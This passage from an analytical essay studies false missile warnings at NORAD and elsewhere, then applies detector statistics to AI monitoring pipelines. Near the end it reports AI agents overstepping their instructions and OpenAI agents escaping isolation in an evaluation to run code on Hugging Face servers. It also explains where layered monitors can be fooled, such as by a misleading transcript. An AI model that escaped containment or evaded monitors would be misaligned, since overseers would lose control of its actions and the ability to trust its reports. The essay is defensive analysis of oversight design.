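| 14 March | Real Soviet missiles, with a possible path to North America | Threat assessment | Strategic Air Command changed its readiness, and an emergency command plane began to roll |
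| 28 May | 2,020 missiles on one display and 9,000 on another, for about six seconds | None | None |
| 3 June | 2 missiles, then 200, with other numbers later | Threat assessment | Bomber crews started their engines, and the Pacific command plane took off |
| 6 June | 2,000 missiles | Missile display | Bomber crews started their engines |

Only the events of 14 March and 3 June count as false alarms under Marsh's definition. On 14 March (15 March in Hart and Goldwater's list), Soviet forces fired missiles from the Kuril Islands during troop training. The system calculates a *fan*, the area where a missile might land, and for one of these missiles the fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference ended after five minutes, when it was clear that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. This was a nuisance alarm, because the sensors had detected real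 missiles that turned out to be harmless. Leaving it out would reduce Marsh's count to five, or 0.71 a year.

Marsh says the sensor site displayed no sign of a launch in any of the six cases. That can't be right for 14 March, when there were real launches to detect. It also conflicts with Hart and Goldwater's account of 3 October 1979, when a radar itself reported a launch after picking up a falling rocket body.

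The false displays of 3 and 6 June came from the same faulty component, and bomber crews started their engines both times. The Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference only on 3 June. Hart and Goldwater explain that the officer called it to close the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Because of that conference, Marsh's count includes the 3 June false alarm but leaves out the nearly identical one on 6 June.

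Personal judgement affected the other cases too. After the call of 3 October 1979, Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the Pentagon duty officer should technically have started a different call, which would have included Brzezinski and the defence secretary. Odom thought the conference of 14 March 1980 was prudent, though it might have been avoidable. If a few duty officers had decided slightly differently, Marsh could have counted four or eight false alarms from the same detections.

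Counting conferences also ignores how serious each one was. On 9 November 1979, simulated data on NORAD's computers looked like a mass attack. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes an account by Robert Gates, a former White House official, in which Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when he heard that other warning systems showed no launches. That night counts as one threat assessment conference, as does the five-minute call about the missiles in Kamchatka.

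Some false displays were never counted. NORAD staff told the Senate investigation that computers or communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year. That would be 14 to 21 times in seven years, but nobody kept records of such failures before June 1980. The display of 28 May lasted six seconds and led to a technical investigation but no conference.

### Why the number of possible threats rose

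Conferences on possible threats rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983, nearly a sixfold increase. Chance is very unlikely to explain the rise, since the 95% intervals for the two counts are 31 to 58 and 225 to 288. The average of 143 a year therefore describes most individual years poorly, and would have been a bad forecast for 1984.

Marsh suggested three reasons for the rise but gave no figures for them. Sensors had become more sensitive, and operators had to keep testing and calibrating them. The Soviet Union was testing more missiles. And the Joint Chiefs of Staff had revised the criteria for calling a missile display conference.

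Hart and Goldwater's half-year figures help show when the change happened. The command posts held 69 conferences on possible threats in the first half of 1980, almost as many as the 78 in all of 1979. Marsh's total for 1980 implies 80 more in the second half. Routine conferences rose even more sharply, from 1,544 in all of 1979 to 2,159 in the first half of 1980.

Much of the jump therefore came before the false alarms of June 1980, so the reforms that followed them can't have caused that part. New sensors are a plausible cause, since they would lead to more conferences of both kinds. In March 1980, NORAD was testing a new submarine-warning radar on the West Coast that was not yet in operation. If the Joint Chiefs had revised their criteria by then, the revision could also explain the jump.

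Between 1980 and 1983, the number of routine conferences fell by 14%, while the number on possible threats rose by 71%. More sensitive sensors would normally have increased both. A change in criteria seems a better explanation, because it could have led staff to treat events they once considered routine as possible threats. If so, some of the rise came from reclassification, and the sensors may not have been raising more alarms.

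More Soviet testing could also have increased the number of possible threats without increasing routine conferences, but if each launch led to one conference, test launches would have had to roughly triple to account for the whole increase. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, a second memo from the defence secretary to Carter, refers to about 50 to 60 Soviet test launches, apparently in a year. The annual number of conferences on possible threats rose by 106 between 1980 and 1983.

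Over the same period, threat assessment conferences stopped. False alarms were more common in 1983 than ever before by Sennott and Crissey's definition, but by Marsh's there had been none for three years.

Luck alone probably doesn't explain the absence of threat assessment conferences after 1980. If each of the six had been equally likely to fall in any of the seven years, the chance of all six falling in the first four years would have been about 3.5%. Marsh credits the care that NORAD took after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. NORAD did make substantial repairs, but the rules for conferences also changed. Budura lists a redefinition of the conferences among the steps taken after 6 June 1980. Marsh adds that by 1985 the NORAD commander would probably stop the process if the sensor site did not confirm a launch, so a computer error like the one on 3 June might no longer lead to a threat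 assessment conference.

The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, cited by the National Security Archive, wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures continued after 1980 but no longer led to alert measures. Three years without a threat assessment conference is also a short record. By the rule of three, it is compatible with a true rate of up to one a year, slightly above the average for the whole seven years.

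All these figures come from peacetime. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, a review of the 1991 Gulf War, found records of at least 60 false alarms of missile attack in the Kuwait theatre during a war of about six weeks. It attributes most of them to misread infrared signals from satellites. Exploding bombs, flares and burning weapons stores gave off heat that could resemble a launch, and commanders preferred a false warning to a late one. The Gulf figures aren't directly comparable with NORAD's, because the Gulf system warned troops of short-range missiles and had a different threshold. But they suggest that the rate from 1977 to 1983 would be a poor guide to the rate during a major conflict, when a false alarm could be most dangerous.

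### Missed attacks and foreign test launches

There were no attacks, so the record contains no missed attacks and recall is undefined. A system that would have caught every Soviet attack could have produced the same table as one that would have caught none, as long as both raised the same false alarms.

Foreign test launches offer some evidence about recall, because they involve real missiles. Marsh explains that NORAD tracked such launches even when it had advance notice of them, and used them to evaluate its system. The conference of 14 March 1980 shows that the sensors could detect missiles fired from the Kuril Islands and follow them to impact. During the Gulf crisis, US Space Command raised five false alarms between 25 and 30 December 1990, and three of them were responses to real Iraqi test firings, so the system had correctly detected a missile even though there was no attack.

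Estimating recall from such cases also requires the number of launches the system failed to detect. NORAD's records of detections don't include missed launches, but an independent list of launches could be used to count them. At least a partial list must have existed, because American intelligence usually told NORAD when a test was due. Neither Marsh nor Brown compares such a list with the launches the sensors detected.

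Suppose an independent list contained 55 launches in one year and the sensors had detected all of them. By the rule of three, the system could still be missing up to 5.5% of launches of that kind. Seven such years without a miss, or 385 launches, would lower the limit to 0.8%.

Even that result would apply only to launches that resembled the tests. Staff often knew that a test was coming, which may have made it easier to recognise. An attack might have been easier to detect than a test because, as Marsh notes, a large number of missiles is a much clearer sign than a single one. But a submarine close to the coast could fire on an unusually low path, which would delay radar detection and leave almost no time for a decision.

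Test launches also check only the first part of the warning process. When the Soviet Union tested a missile, the sensors were supposed to detect it and the officers were supposed to judge it harmless. In an attack, the officers would have to reach the opposite conclusion, and none of them had ever faced a real attack. Marsh worried that after decades of peace, people might hesitate to believe a genuine warning. Experiments on detecting rare targets in other fields, such as mammography, partly support this concern.

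The controllers had dealt well with false data in June 1980, but Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether they could have recognised a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come just before it. The defence secretary had a similar concern, and told Carter that he was determined to prevent repeated false alarms from causing people to ignore a real one.

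## What caused the false missile warnings: faulty parts, natural phenomena and tests

The false missile warnings came from broken equipment, from natural phenomena and stray objects that looked like missiles, and from tests that looked like attacks. All three causes also appear in years before the American record of 1977 to 1983 and in the Soviet and Russian warning systems.

For each case, it helps to separate the fault (the underlying defect) from the trigger (the circumstance that activated it), and to ask why nothing stopped the wrong output before people acted on it. This *failure to contain* the error is often the easiest part to fix, because engineers can add a check without knowing which component will break next.

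### The chip that wrote 2s over zeros

A communications device called a multiplexer turned the results from NORAD's computers into messages for the other command posts. NORAD sent messages all the time, even when it had nothing to report, so that staff could tell whether the lines were working. According to Hart and Goldwater, these filler messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the numbers of missiles. In May and June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip in the multiplexer replaced some of the zeros with 2s. A command post could then receive 002 or 200 instead of 000, a false warning of 2 or 200 approaching missiles.

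The 2s appeared at random, in different parts of the message and on different lines, so the command posts saw different false attacks. On 3 June, the Strategic Air Command's display showed 200 missiles while the Pentagon's at first showed none. Most of the false numbers, such as 200, 2,000 and 2,020, fit this explanation. The Department of Defense also reported 9,000 missiles on 28 May and 6 on 6 June, which do not fit. The displays may have added up the numbers in several spaces, but neither the department nor the two senators explained these figures.

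The evidence that the chip was at fault is good but incomplete. The Department of Defense traced all three events to the same multiplexer, and Ford Aerospace, one of NORAD's contractors, concluded that the chip had caused the two June alarms. Four separate analyses ruled out tarnish on its pins as a factor. But nobody found out what made the chip fail when it did. In a July 1980 memo described by the National Security Archive, the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected circuit to fail again in tests.

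The broken chip caused a false attack warning because of the filler message's format. In a different format, the same 2s would only have garbled a line test. NORAD also didn't check its outgoing messages against the data its computers had produced. Its own screens received their data by another route and showed no attack, so staff there could not see what they were sending. The Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber crews at any sign of attack. GAO concluded that better procedures and software checks could have prevented these alarms.

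Staff contained the error on 3 June. Hart and Goldwater list three reasons why they dismissed the data: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different things. But disagreement between command posts is weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. Bowsher (1985), in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, told Congress as head of GAO that NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts processed data differently. They could therefore reach different assessments from the same real data.

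An unrelated computer error led to the seven-minute conference of 21 June 1978. NORAD traced the error to PARCS, a radar that tracks missiles in the last part of their flight. Odom noted that an attack was very unlikely from the beginning, because other sensors should have detected the missiles before PARCS did.

### The moon, a falling rocket and sunlit clouds

In October 1960, the new early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which led to a report of a missile attack. Staff quickly realised it was false, according to the National Security Archive. A radar echo takes about 2.6 seconds to return from the moon, much longer than from a missile. If a radar sends out many pulses in that time, a late echo of an old pulse can look like a prompt echo of a new one, which makes a distant object seem close. The fault in such a case is a design that doesn't allow for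 late echoes, and the trigger is the moon moving into the beam.

In a similar error on 3 October 1979, the radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, detected a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and reported a missile launch. Odom, who joined the conference call at 4 a.m., wrote that the radar predicted an impact 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. Mount Hebo was one of three radars on the West Coast, and no other radar confirmed the track. As the predicted time of impact passed, the Pentagon duty officer decided not to bring in more senior people.

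During the call, NORAD repeatedly said it had high confidence in the system, which Odom found chilling with only four or five minutes left to act. But a radar that is working perfectly can still be tracking something harmless. A few weeks earlier, PARCS had accurately reported, with high confidence, an object that was also falling out of orbit.

Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system falsely reported several missile launches because of sunlight reflected from high clouds. Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that American warning satellites look down on the Earth's surface, where natural phenomena can resemble a launch. To avoid such false alarms, the Soviet satellites instead viewed the American missile fields from a glancing angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. That night, however, the sun,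 a satellite and the missile fields were aligned so that the reflection was at its strongest. The system had become operational only the year before, and Forden suggests that this may have been the first time the alignment had occurred.

Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the bunker that monitored the satellites, refused to pass the alarm to his superiors. He later explained that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." Petrov was right about what a real attack would probably look like, but his reasoning worked only because the sunlight happened to produce a small number of false missiles. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles if the system had reported hundreds. Petrov's reasoning would not have exposed the false attack of November 1979, when NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines alone.

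### The "training tape" of 9 November 1979

That false attack appeared while NORAD was testing its new computer system, 427M, with software that simulated a Soviet attack. The simulated data somehow passed into the live warning display. The usual explanation is that someone at NORAD loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. Newspapers reported this at the time from Pentagon briefings, and Forden repeats it, but the National Security Archive calls it a distortion.

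A review board spent four months investigating the cause of the false warning. Hartinger (1980), the NORAD commander, compared it to an aircraft accident investigation board. The board finished its last test on 14 February 1980 without reproducing the exact failure of a device called the Message Generator Recorder. Hartinger left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

The trigger was therefore a software test, but the fault remains undetermined. Later accounts are often more certain. Smith, in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, an article from a US military base, says that the testers ran the scenario on the operational system instead of the backup. That would be a clear human error, but the board did not establish one. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because better labels and training might stop someone from loading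 the wrong tape but wouldn't stop a computer from sending test data to the wrong place. Physically separating the test computer from the live one protects against both.

The 3 a.m. phone call to Brzezinski that Robert Gates describes may have come during the false alarm of 3 June 1980 rather than that of 9 November 1979. Gates blames exercise tapes for the alarm, and the National Security Archive dates the call to 9 November. But Forden says that day's alarm began shortly before 9 a.m. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates the call to 3 June, when the first false missiles appeared at 2:26 a.m. Washington time. The numbers also fit June better. Gates describes a report of 250 missiles and then one of 2,200, while on 3 June the Strategic Air Command's display showed 200 and then, six minutes into the alarm, 2,020.

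Sensor data showed that the November attack warning was false. According to Brown's explanation, which Odom (1979) passed on to Carter in *NORAD False Alarm*, staff at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that satellites and radars were working normally but had detected no missiles. Brown's account has officers conclusively rejecting the threat in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time until NORAD's assessment as eight minutes, possibly because it counts from a different point.

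NORAD had seen the danger of testing on a live system. Its officers told Senator Hart that they had asked for a separate test computer and that their superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, Brown assured Carter that a repeat was now impossible because a new rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning.

### Test data sent as real in March 1980

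Less than four months later, NORAD received test data as if it were real on two consecutive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe both cases. On 5 March, technicians were running simulations at PAVE PAWS, the new submarine-warning radar on the West Coast. The first two went well, but during the third the radar's computer classified one simulated target as real. NORAD called a missile display conference within a minute. The simulation had triggered a software fault. It did little harm because a general was watching the test and everyone knew that the radar was not yet in operation.

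On 6 March, a switch in the wrong position at a satellite ground station in Australia allowed test data to be sent out as real. Nobody disputes what the switch did, but accounts differ on why it was in the wrong position. According to the Joint Chiefs' memo, an operator in Australia set it wrongly. An undersecretary of defence wrote the same day that the station had followed an incorrect order from Buckley, another ground station. An investigator could therefore classify the error as one person's slip or as a bad instruction that someone carried out correctly.

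NORAD contained this error mainly because it had prepared for one. It had told all participants about the test 72 hours in advance, turned on lights in its command centre to show that it was under way, and kept everyone on an open voice line. Those involved knew about the problem immediately, and no forces reacted. In November 1979, by contrast, the operations staff could not immediately tell that the attack on their display was false.

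### Other countries' launches

Some false alarms came from real rockets that other countries had launched for training or research. When the Soviet Union launched missiles on 14 March 1980, the fan of possible landing places included Oregon. It is hard to identify a fault in this case. A radar has few measurements early in a flight, so the fan can be wide, and including Oregon may have been correct given the measurements available at that point.

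The Norwegian research rocket of 25 January 1995 also worked as intended. Norwegian and American scientists launched it from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights, and it climbed to nearly 930 miles. Forden says it looked to Russian radar technicians like an American Trident missile sent to blind their radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. President Yeltsin activated the device that links the Russian president to his military advisers, and said the next day that he had used it for the first time.

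Forden argues that Yeltsin was probably never shown signs of a massive attack, because Russia's satellites were still continuously watching the American missile fields. Poor communication may explain why the alarm was not contained. A notice issued before the launch evidently did not prevent the alarm.

### Why 6 June 1980 fits two categories

Brzezinski (1980) passed on a fact sheet dated 4 June that described the cause of the 3 June false alarm as still undetermined. To find the faulty component, NORAD put its computers back into the configuration of 3 June and tried to reproduce the error. It succeeded on the afternoon of 6 June, but the lines to the other command posts were still live, and bomber crews started their engines again.

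A diagnostic test triggered the fault in the chip. The software that NORAD had installed after 3 June to catch the bad messages did not immediately detect the error, and the Strategic Air Command was still under instruction to alert its crews at any sign of attack. False missiles kept appearing on displays while engineers searched for the cause.

The 6 June warning counts as a faulty part if investigators classify failures by fault, and as test activity if they classify them by trigger. The PAVE PAWS case of 5 March has the same ambiguity, since a software error turned a simulation into an alarm. Mount Hebo could count as a stray object or as a radar with poor software. A taxonomy with separate entries for fault, trigger and failure to contain avoids this choice and keeps the information engineers need for a repair.

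### Which causes led to serious alarms

Ambiguous detections by sensors were much more common than internal errors, but they rarely led to a threat assessment conference. From January 1979 to June 1980, the command posts held 147 conferences on possible threats. Two detections, the rocket body at Mount Hebo and the missiles from the Kuril Islands, each led to a threat assessment conference. NORAD estimated that there were two or three malfunctions a year, which would be three to 4.5 over the same 18 months, and one malfunction led to a threat assessment conference. At least three tests sent simulated data into the system as real, and one of these tests also led to such a conference.

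| Cause | Events in 18 months | Threat assessment conferences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible threats detected by sensors | 147 | 2 | 1.4% |
| Malfunctions | 3 to 4.5 (estimate) | 1 | 22–33% |
| Test data taken as real | 3 known cases | 1 | 33% |

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. If there were four malfunctions, there were 154 events in all, seven of them malfunctions or tests. If the four conferences had been assigned to these events at random, the probability that at least two would involve a malfunction or test would be about 1%.

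The percentages are very uncertain, because those for malfunctions and test data each depend on a single conference. Without records of malfunctions, NORAD's staff may have forgotten harmless ones, which would make the true share lower. The events were not fully independent, since one chip caused three of them in ten days. Some of the 147 conferences may also have dealt with malfunctions or test data, so the categories may overlap.

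Still, internal errors may escalate further than sensor detections because a simulated attack or a faulty message can bypass much of the officers' analysis and appear on the display as a finished warning. When a sensor detects something, officers can check where it is heading and whether it behaves like a missile. Brown told Carter that Soviet test launches generally flew in harmless directions, so duty officers quickly dismissed most of them. Simulations are also designed to look like real attacks.

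### Repairing faulty parts and checking messages

A worn or defective component can work for years, fail several times in a few days, and then cause no more trouble once someone replaces or bypasses it. The chip followed this pattern. After the 6 June alarm, NORAD bypassed the multiplexer by switching to a backup computer. The three events are therefore not evidence of a steady rate of about 100 a year. But the fix did not protect against other faults, and Brown warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert.

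Message checks offer broader protection because they can catch errors from many components. Hart and Goldwater list several that NORAD adopted. It removed the spaces for missile numbers from the filler message. It added a display of what it was sending to the other command posts, and an alarm that sounded whenever an actual warning went out. New software traced each message through its preparation to check that the output matched the input.

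Another addition was a *cyclic redundancy check*. The sender calculates a short check number from the message and sends both together. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the numbers differ. If the check number had 16 binary digits, for example, about one random corruption in 65,000 would go unnoticed. The sender has to calculate the number before the message reaches the part that might fail, because if the chip changes a zero to a 2 first, the check number will match the corrupted message.

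These checks can't show whether the original data are true. The simulated attack of November 1979 could have passed all of them, because a message can carry false data without any transmission error. NORAD and the Strategic Air Command therefore also changed how people responded to warnings. According to *3/6 June False Indications*, the Strategic Air Command would no longer raise its readiness until NORAD had reported confidence in its system or direct data had arrived from satellites or PAVE PAWS. Waiting for this confirmation delays the response, which matters most for missiles launched from submarines.

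### Telling missiles from other objects

Natural phenomena and stray objects can keep causing false alarms because they recur. The moon rises every day, and old rocket bodies keep falling out of orbit. The risk seems highest when a sensor is new, before its operators have seen the full range of harmless events. The moon echo at Thule came in the year the United States activated its early-warning radars, and the Soviet false alarm came about a year after the Soviet Union's satellites entered service.

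The natural remedy is to get better at distinguishing missiles from sunlight and falling objects. The Soviet Union apparently launched more satellites just to view the American missile fields from a second angle, so that at least one would be free of reflected sunlight. For falling objects, radar operators can compare a track with a list of satellites about to fall. NORAD already had a centre that tracked objects in orbit and predicted where they would fall, but GAO found that the centre's computers were too weak to use the most accurate method for most of the more than 4,000 objects. GAO did not link this weakness to the Mount Hebo alarm, but more accurate predictions would make a falling object easier to recognise.

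GAO considered the November 1979 and June 1980 alarms preventable, but expected that sensors would still sometimes report false launches, because no system can cover every exception. Operators may also accept some false alarms to warn people sooner, as in the American doctrine of "assured" warning for regional forces that Hayes (2026) describes in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*.

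### Keeping tests separate

The danger from tests depends on the amount of testing, which tends to increase when a system is new or under repair. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960, or about 0.4 a year. There were four threat assessment conferences in the 18 months from January 1979, or 2.7 a year. The two counts may use different definitions, but an increase would not be surprising, because NORAD brought the 427M system on line in 1979. The system was not due to reach initial operational capability until November 1981, and until then NORAD had to develop and test it while relying on it for warnings. The November 1979 and June 1980 alarms both came from 427M.

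NORAD got its separate test facility, which cost $16 million. Forden describes it as a place to train operators, which fits the training tape story, but GAO says it was for developing and testing software away from the live system. It began limited operation in September 1980, too late to prevent the alarm of 6 June.

Some exercises still have to use the live network because they test how radars and command posts work together. A unit now called the Test Control Flight, set up in 1980 to keep test data apart from real data, does NORAD's side of this work. Smith says it handles about 150 test and exercise configurations a year, with all participants on a conference call, and has never had an anomalous incident. Ten years at that pace without an incident would be 1,500 clean configurations, which by the rule of three would put the true rate below 1 in 500. That still allows about one incident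 every three years, though a longer clean record would lower the limit.

Labels on test data help when it can't be kept completely separate from real data, but they can fail, as the switch in Australia did. They can also make staff more likely to miss a real attack if staff assume that everything they see during an exercise is simulated. AI developers face a similar problem when they test monitors on live traffic.

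Bowsher told Congress in 1985 that NORAD had addressed the deficiencies that caused the failures of 1979 and 1980, but that false warnings had continued.

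## Combining detectors and the problem of shared errors

Officers rejected the false missile warnings of June 1980 partly because no sensor had detected a launch. Comparing detectors like this can remove false alarms or catch incidents that one detector would miss. How well it works depends on whether the detectors make different mistakes.

### Either detector or both

Suppose an operator runs two monitors over the same transcripts. An *either* rule raises an alarm when at least one monitor flags a transcript, while a *both* rule raises one only when both do.

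Suppose the monitors have miss rates m₁ and m₂, false positive rates f₁ and f₂, and independent errors. The either rule misses a fraction m₁m₂ of the incidents and wrongly flags about f₁ + f₂ of the harmless transcripts. The both rule misses about m₁ + m₂ of the incidents and wrongly flags f₁f₂ of the harmless transcripts. The table applies these rules to two monitors that each perform like the illustrative one, which catches 9 of 10 incidents a day and raises 1,000 false alarms a day.

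| Rule | Incidents caught a day | Incidents missed a day | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Either, with independent errors | 9.9 | 0.1 | 2,000 |
| Both, with independent errors | 8.1 | 1.9 | 1 |

The both rule looks remarkable here, with one false alarm instead of 1,000, but that number is very fragile. Let ρ be the correlation between the two monitors' false alarms, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the monitors always raise them together. If both monitors have false positive rate f, the chance that they both flag a harmless transcript is

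f² + ρf(1 − f)

When f is 0.1%, the first term is one in a million. A correlation of 0.01 adds ten in a million, so the operator gets 11 false alarms a day instead of one. A correlation of 0.5 raises that to about 500.

The same formula works for misses. If each monitor misses 10% of incidents and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the either rule misses 5.5% of incidents, compared with 1% if the misses were independent. Two exact copies of a monitor would make the same errors, so running both would give the same results as running one.

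### A second look at each alarm

Developers usually save money by running the second detector only on events the first one flagged. Both detectors must still flag an event before it reaches a person.

Suppose a second stage reviews the illustrative monitor's 9 real and 1,000 false alarms, and keeps 90% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 8.1 real alarms and 10 false ones, so precision rises from 0.9% to 45%. If the second stage instead keeps half the false alarms, because both stages flag many of the same harmless transcripts, 500 remain and precision is only 1.6%.

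A test on ordinary traffic could easily fail to reveal this problem, because the first stage's false alarms make up only 0.1% of harmless transcripts. A second stage that wrongly flagged half of them could still have a false positive rate of 1% on all harmless traffic. To find out how well the second stage will work, the developer has to test it on the first stage's false alarms.

Even an independent second stage can cost more than it saves. This one removes 990 false alarms a day, saving $19,800 at the earlier illustrative cost of $20 each, but it also discards 0.9 real incidents a day. If a miss costs more than about $22,000, it is cheaper to have people read all 1,009 alarms, provided there are enough reviewers and they stay alert.

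Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a two-stage reviewer of this kind. By default, the agent asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users tire of these requests and stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, software reviews the agent's actions instead.

The blog gu-log (2026) reports Anthropic's tests of the first stage alone and of the full pipeline. On 10,000 real tool calls, the false positive rate was 8.5% with the first stage alone and 0.4% with the full pipeline. But the full pipeline also missed more. Its miss rate was 17%, up from 6.6%, on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and 5.7%, up from 1.8%, on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

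The second stage therefore removed about 95% of the false alarms but also about 11% of the real cases that the first stage had caught. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs.

### Confirmation by two kinds of sensor

The American missile warning system used an either rule for minor responses, so a detection by a single sensor was enough for the duty officers to hold a conference. A nuclear launch, which is irreversible, fell under a both rule. According to Marsh, American policy required *dual phenomenology*, meaning that two different kinds of sensors, normally the infrared satellites and the ground radars, had to detect the same attack.

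Two detectors are less likely to make the same mistake if they measure different physical effects. Sunlight on clouds can look like a rocket's flame to an infrared sensor, but it doesn't produce a radar track. Radar can pick up an echo from the moon, but an infrared sensor won't detect a matching burst of heat.

The drawback of requiring both detections was delay. In Marsh's timeline, the second detection comes 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after launch. For a submarine-launched missile with a 12-minute flight, allowing three minutes to carry out the order would leave the president at most 2.5 minutes to decide, and possibly none. The rule could therefore prevent a response to a real attack even if every sensor worked.

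Marsh compared this policy with *launch-on-warning*, under which the president might act on a warning from only one kind of sensor. If there were one false alarm a year, the president would have to decide whether to launch about that often. Marsh then estimated how often two false alarms would occur close enough together to seem to confirm each other.

The calculation treats false alarms as a Poisson process with a combined rate λ of one a year. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. For two such alarms to overlap by the three minutes needed to launch, the second has to begin within 27 minutes of the first. The probability of that is

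1 − e^(−λw) ≈ λw = 27 / 525,600 ≈ 0.000051

where w is the 27-minute window and 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year. About one false alarm in 19,467 would have another close behind it. With one false alarm a year, the average wait is 19,467 years. For submarine missiles, Marsh used a nine-minute window and got 58,400 years.

Marsh called these lower limits because two alarms would count as confirmation only if they were from different families of sensors and roughly agreed on where the missiles came from and where they would land.

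### Testing Marsh's estimate

The rate of coincidences is λ²w, so if the false alarm rate λ is off by some factor, the rate of coincidences is off by the square of that factor. Marsh's table implies a false alarm rate of 0.86 a year, which gives a wait of about 26,500 years for a coincidence. Across the 95% confidence interval for that rate, the wait ranges from about 5,500 to 200,000 years.

The definition of a false alarm matters even more. If every conference on a possible threat counted as one, there would be 143 a year, and two would begin within 27 minutes of each other about once a year. Most of those conferences ended quickly, so few pairs would overlap for long, but the result varies so much with the definition that the figure of 19,467 is not reliable to five digits.

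Independence is a much more important assumption. A *common-cause failure* occurs when one cause makes several detectors wrong at the same time. If a share β of false alarms reaches both families of sensors through a common cause, the rate of double alarms is approximately

βλ + λ²w

Suppose β is 5%. With one false alarm a year, there would be a double alarm about every 20 years, nearly 1,000 times as often as Marsh estimated, and almost none would be independent coincidences. Even if only one false alarm in 19,467 had a common cause, double alarms would be twice as frequent as Marsh estimated.

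Marsh's six false alarms were too few to show that β was that low. Even if none of them had reached both kinds of sensor, the true share could still have been as high as 39% at 95% confidence. Showing that it was below 5% would take about 60 false alarms with none shared, or about 60 years at Marsh's rate.

Both kinds of sensor could also plausibly raise a false alarm for the same reason. A real rocket on a harmless flight, like the Soviet missiles fired from the Kuril Islands in March 1980, gives off heat and reflects radar, so both can correctly detect it. Dual phenomenology helps establish that a missile exists, but it provides much less evidence of the missile's purpose.

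NORAD's computer system was another possible common cause. Marsh notes that the northern radars, which were meant to confirm a land-based attack, reported only to NORAD, so a fault there could have sent the other command posts a false radar confirmation. Simulated attack data could also have imitated several sensors at once, although in November 1979 the direct sensor data showed that the attack was simulated.

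If double false alarms happened every 20 years, accidental wars would be rarer than that, because officers would still look for other evidence and the president would still have to order a launch. Marsh also expected that a second alarm might make officers more suspicious of a malfunction if they had already judged the first one false.

### OpenAI's four layers

The monitoring system that OpenAI described in October 2026 has four layers, numbered from zero. NDTV Profit and Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) give the details:

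- Layer 0 consists of the activation probes. OpenAI samples 5% of what they let through because it is still assessing whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
- Layer 1 is the AI reviewer, which has the same context that the agent had when it acted. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.
- Layer 2 is the investigative agent, which can read the monitored agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment. One version looks for security incidents that need intervention, and another looks for behaviour that alignment researchers should study.
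- Layer 3 handles sensitive work. It automatically compares the transcript with network logs and other technical records before deciding whether to alert a person.

The traffic that skips Layer 0 includes OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. For this traffic, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up space. Because a single turn can be long, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

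Layers 1 and 2 both use language models to read much the same text, so a misleading transcript could fool both. Network logs provide a different kind of evidence, as radar does for missile warning. An agent might describe a connection as harmless in its transcript when the logs show that it went to an outside server. But Layer 3 examines only the cases that earlier layers send to it, so it can correct their false alarms but not their misses.

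OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a broader approach that uses several safeguards to reduce dependence on any one. It pairs monitoring with sandboxing, which confines a model to an isolated environment. This resembles an either rule, since either safeguard might stop the harm. The four monitoring layers work more like a both rule, because a later layer can dismiss an alarm from an earlier one. Adding monitoring layers therefore doesn't necessarily reduce misses.

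Safeguards can also fail together for the same reason, and adding more of them does not help if they are all switched off. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation and ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Diario TI, OpenAI had not activated its monitors for misaligned behaviour in those evaluations.

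### Starting with a cheap probe

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published pipelines in January 2026 that start with a probe. A probe needs little computation because it reuses numbers the monitored model has already calculated. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a mid-sized model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), while even a small separate language model would need about 8 billion.

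Anthropic's pipeline looks for attempts to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe checks every exchange as the model writes its answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange. The pipeline then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. This is a compromise between flagging an exchange when either detector does and flagging it only when both do, since a very high score from one detector can outweigh a doubtful score from the other.

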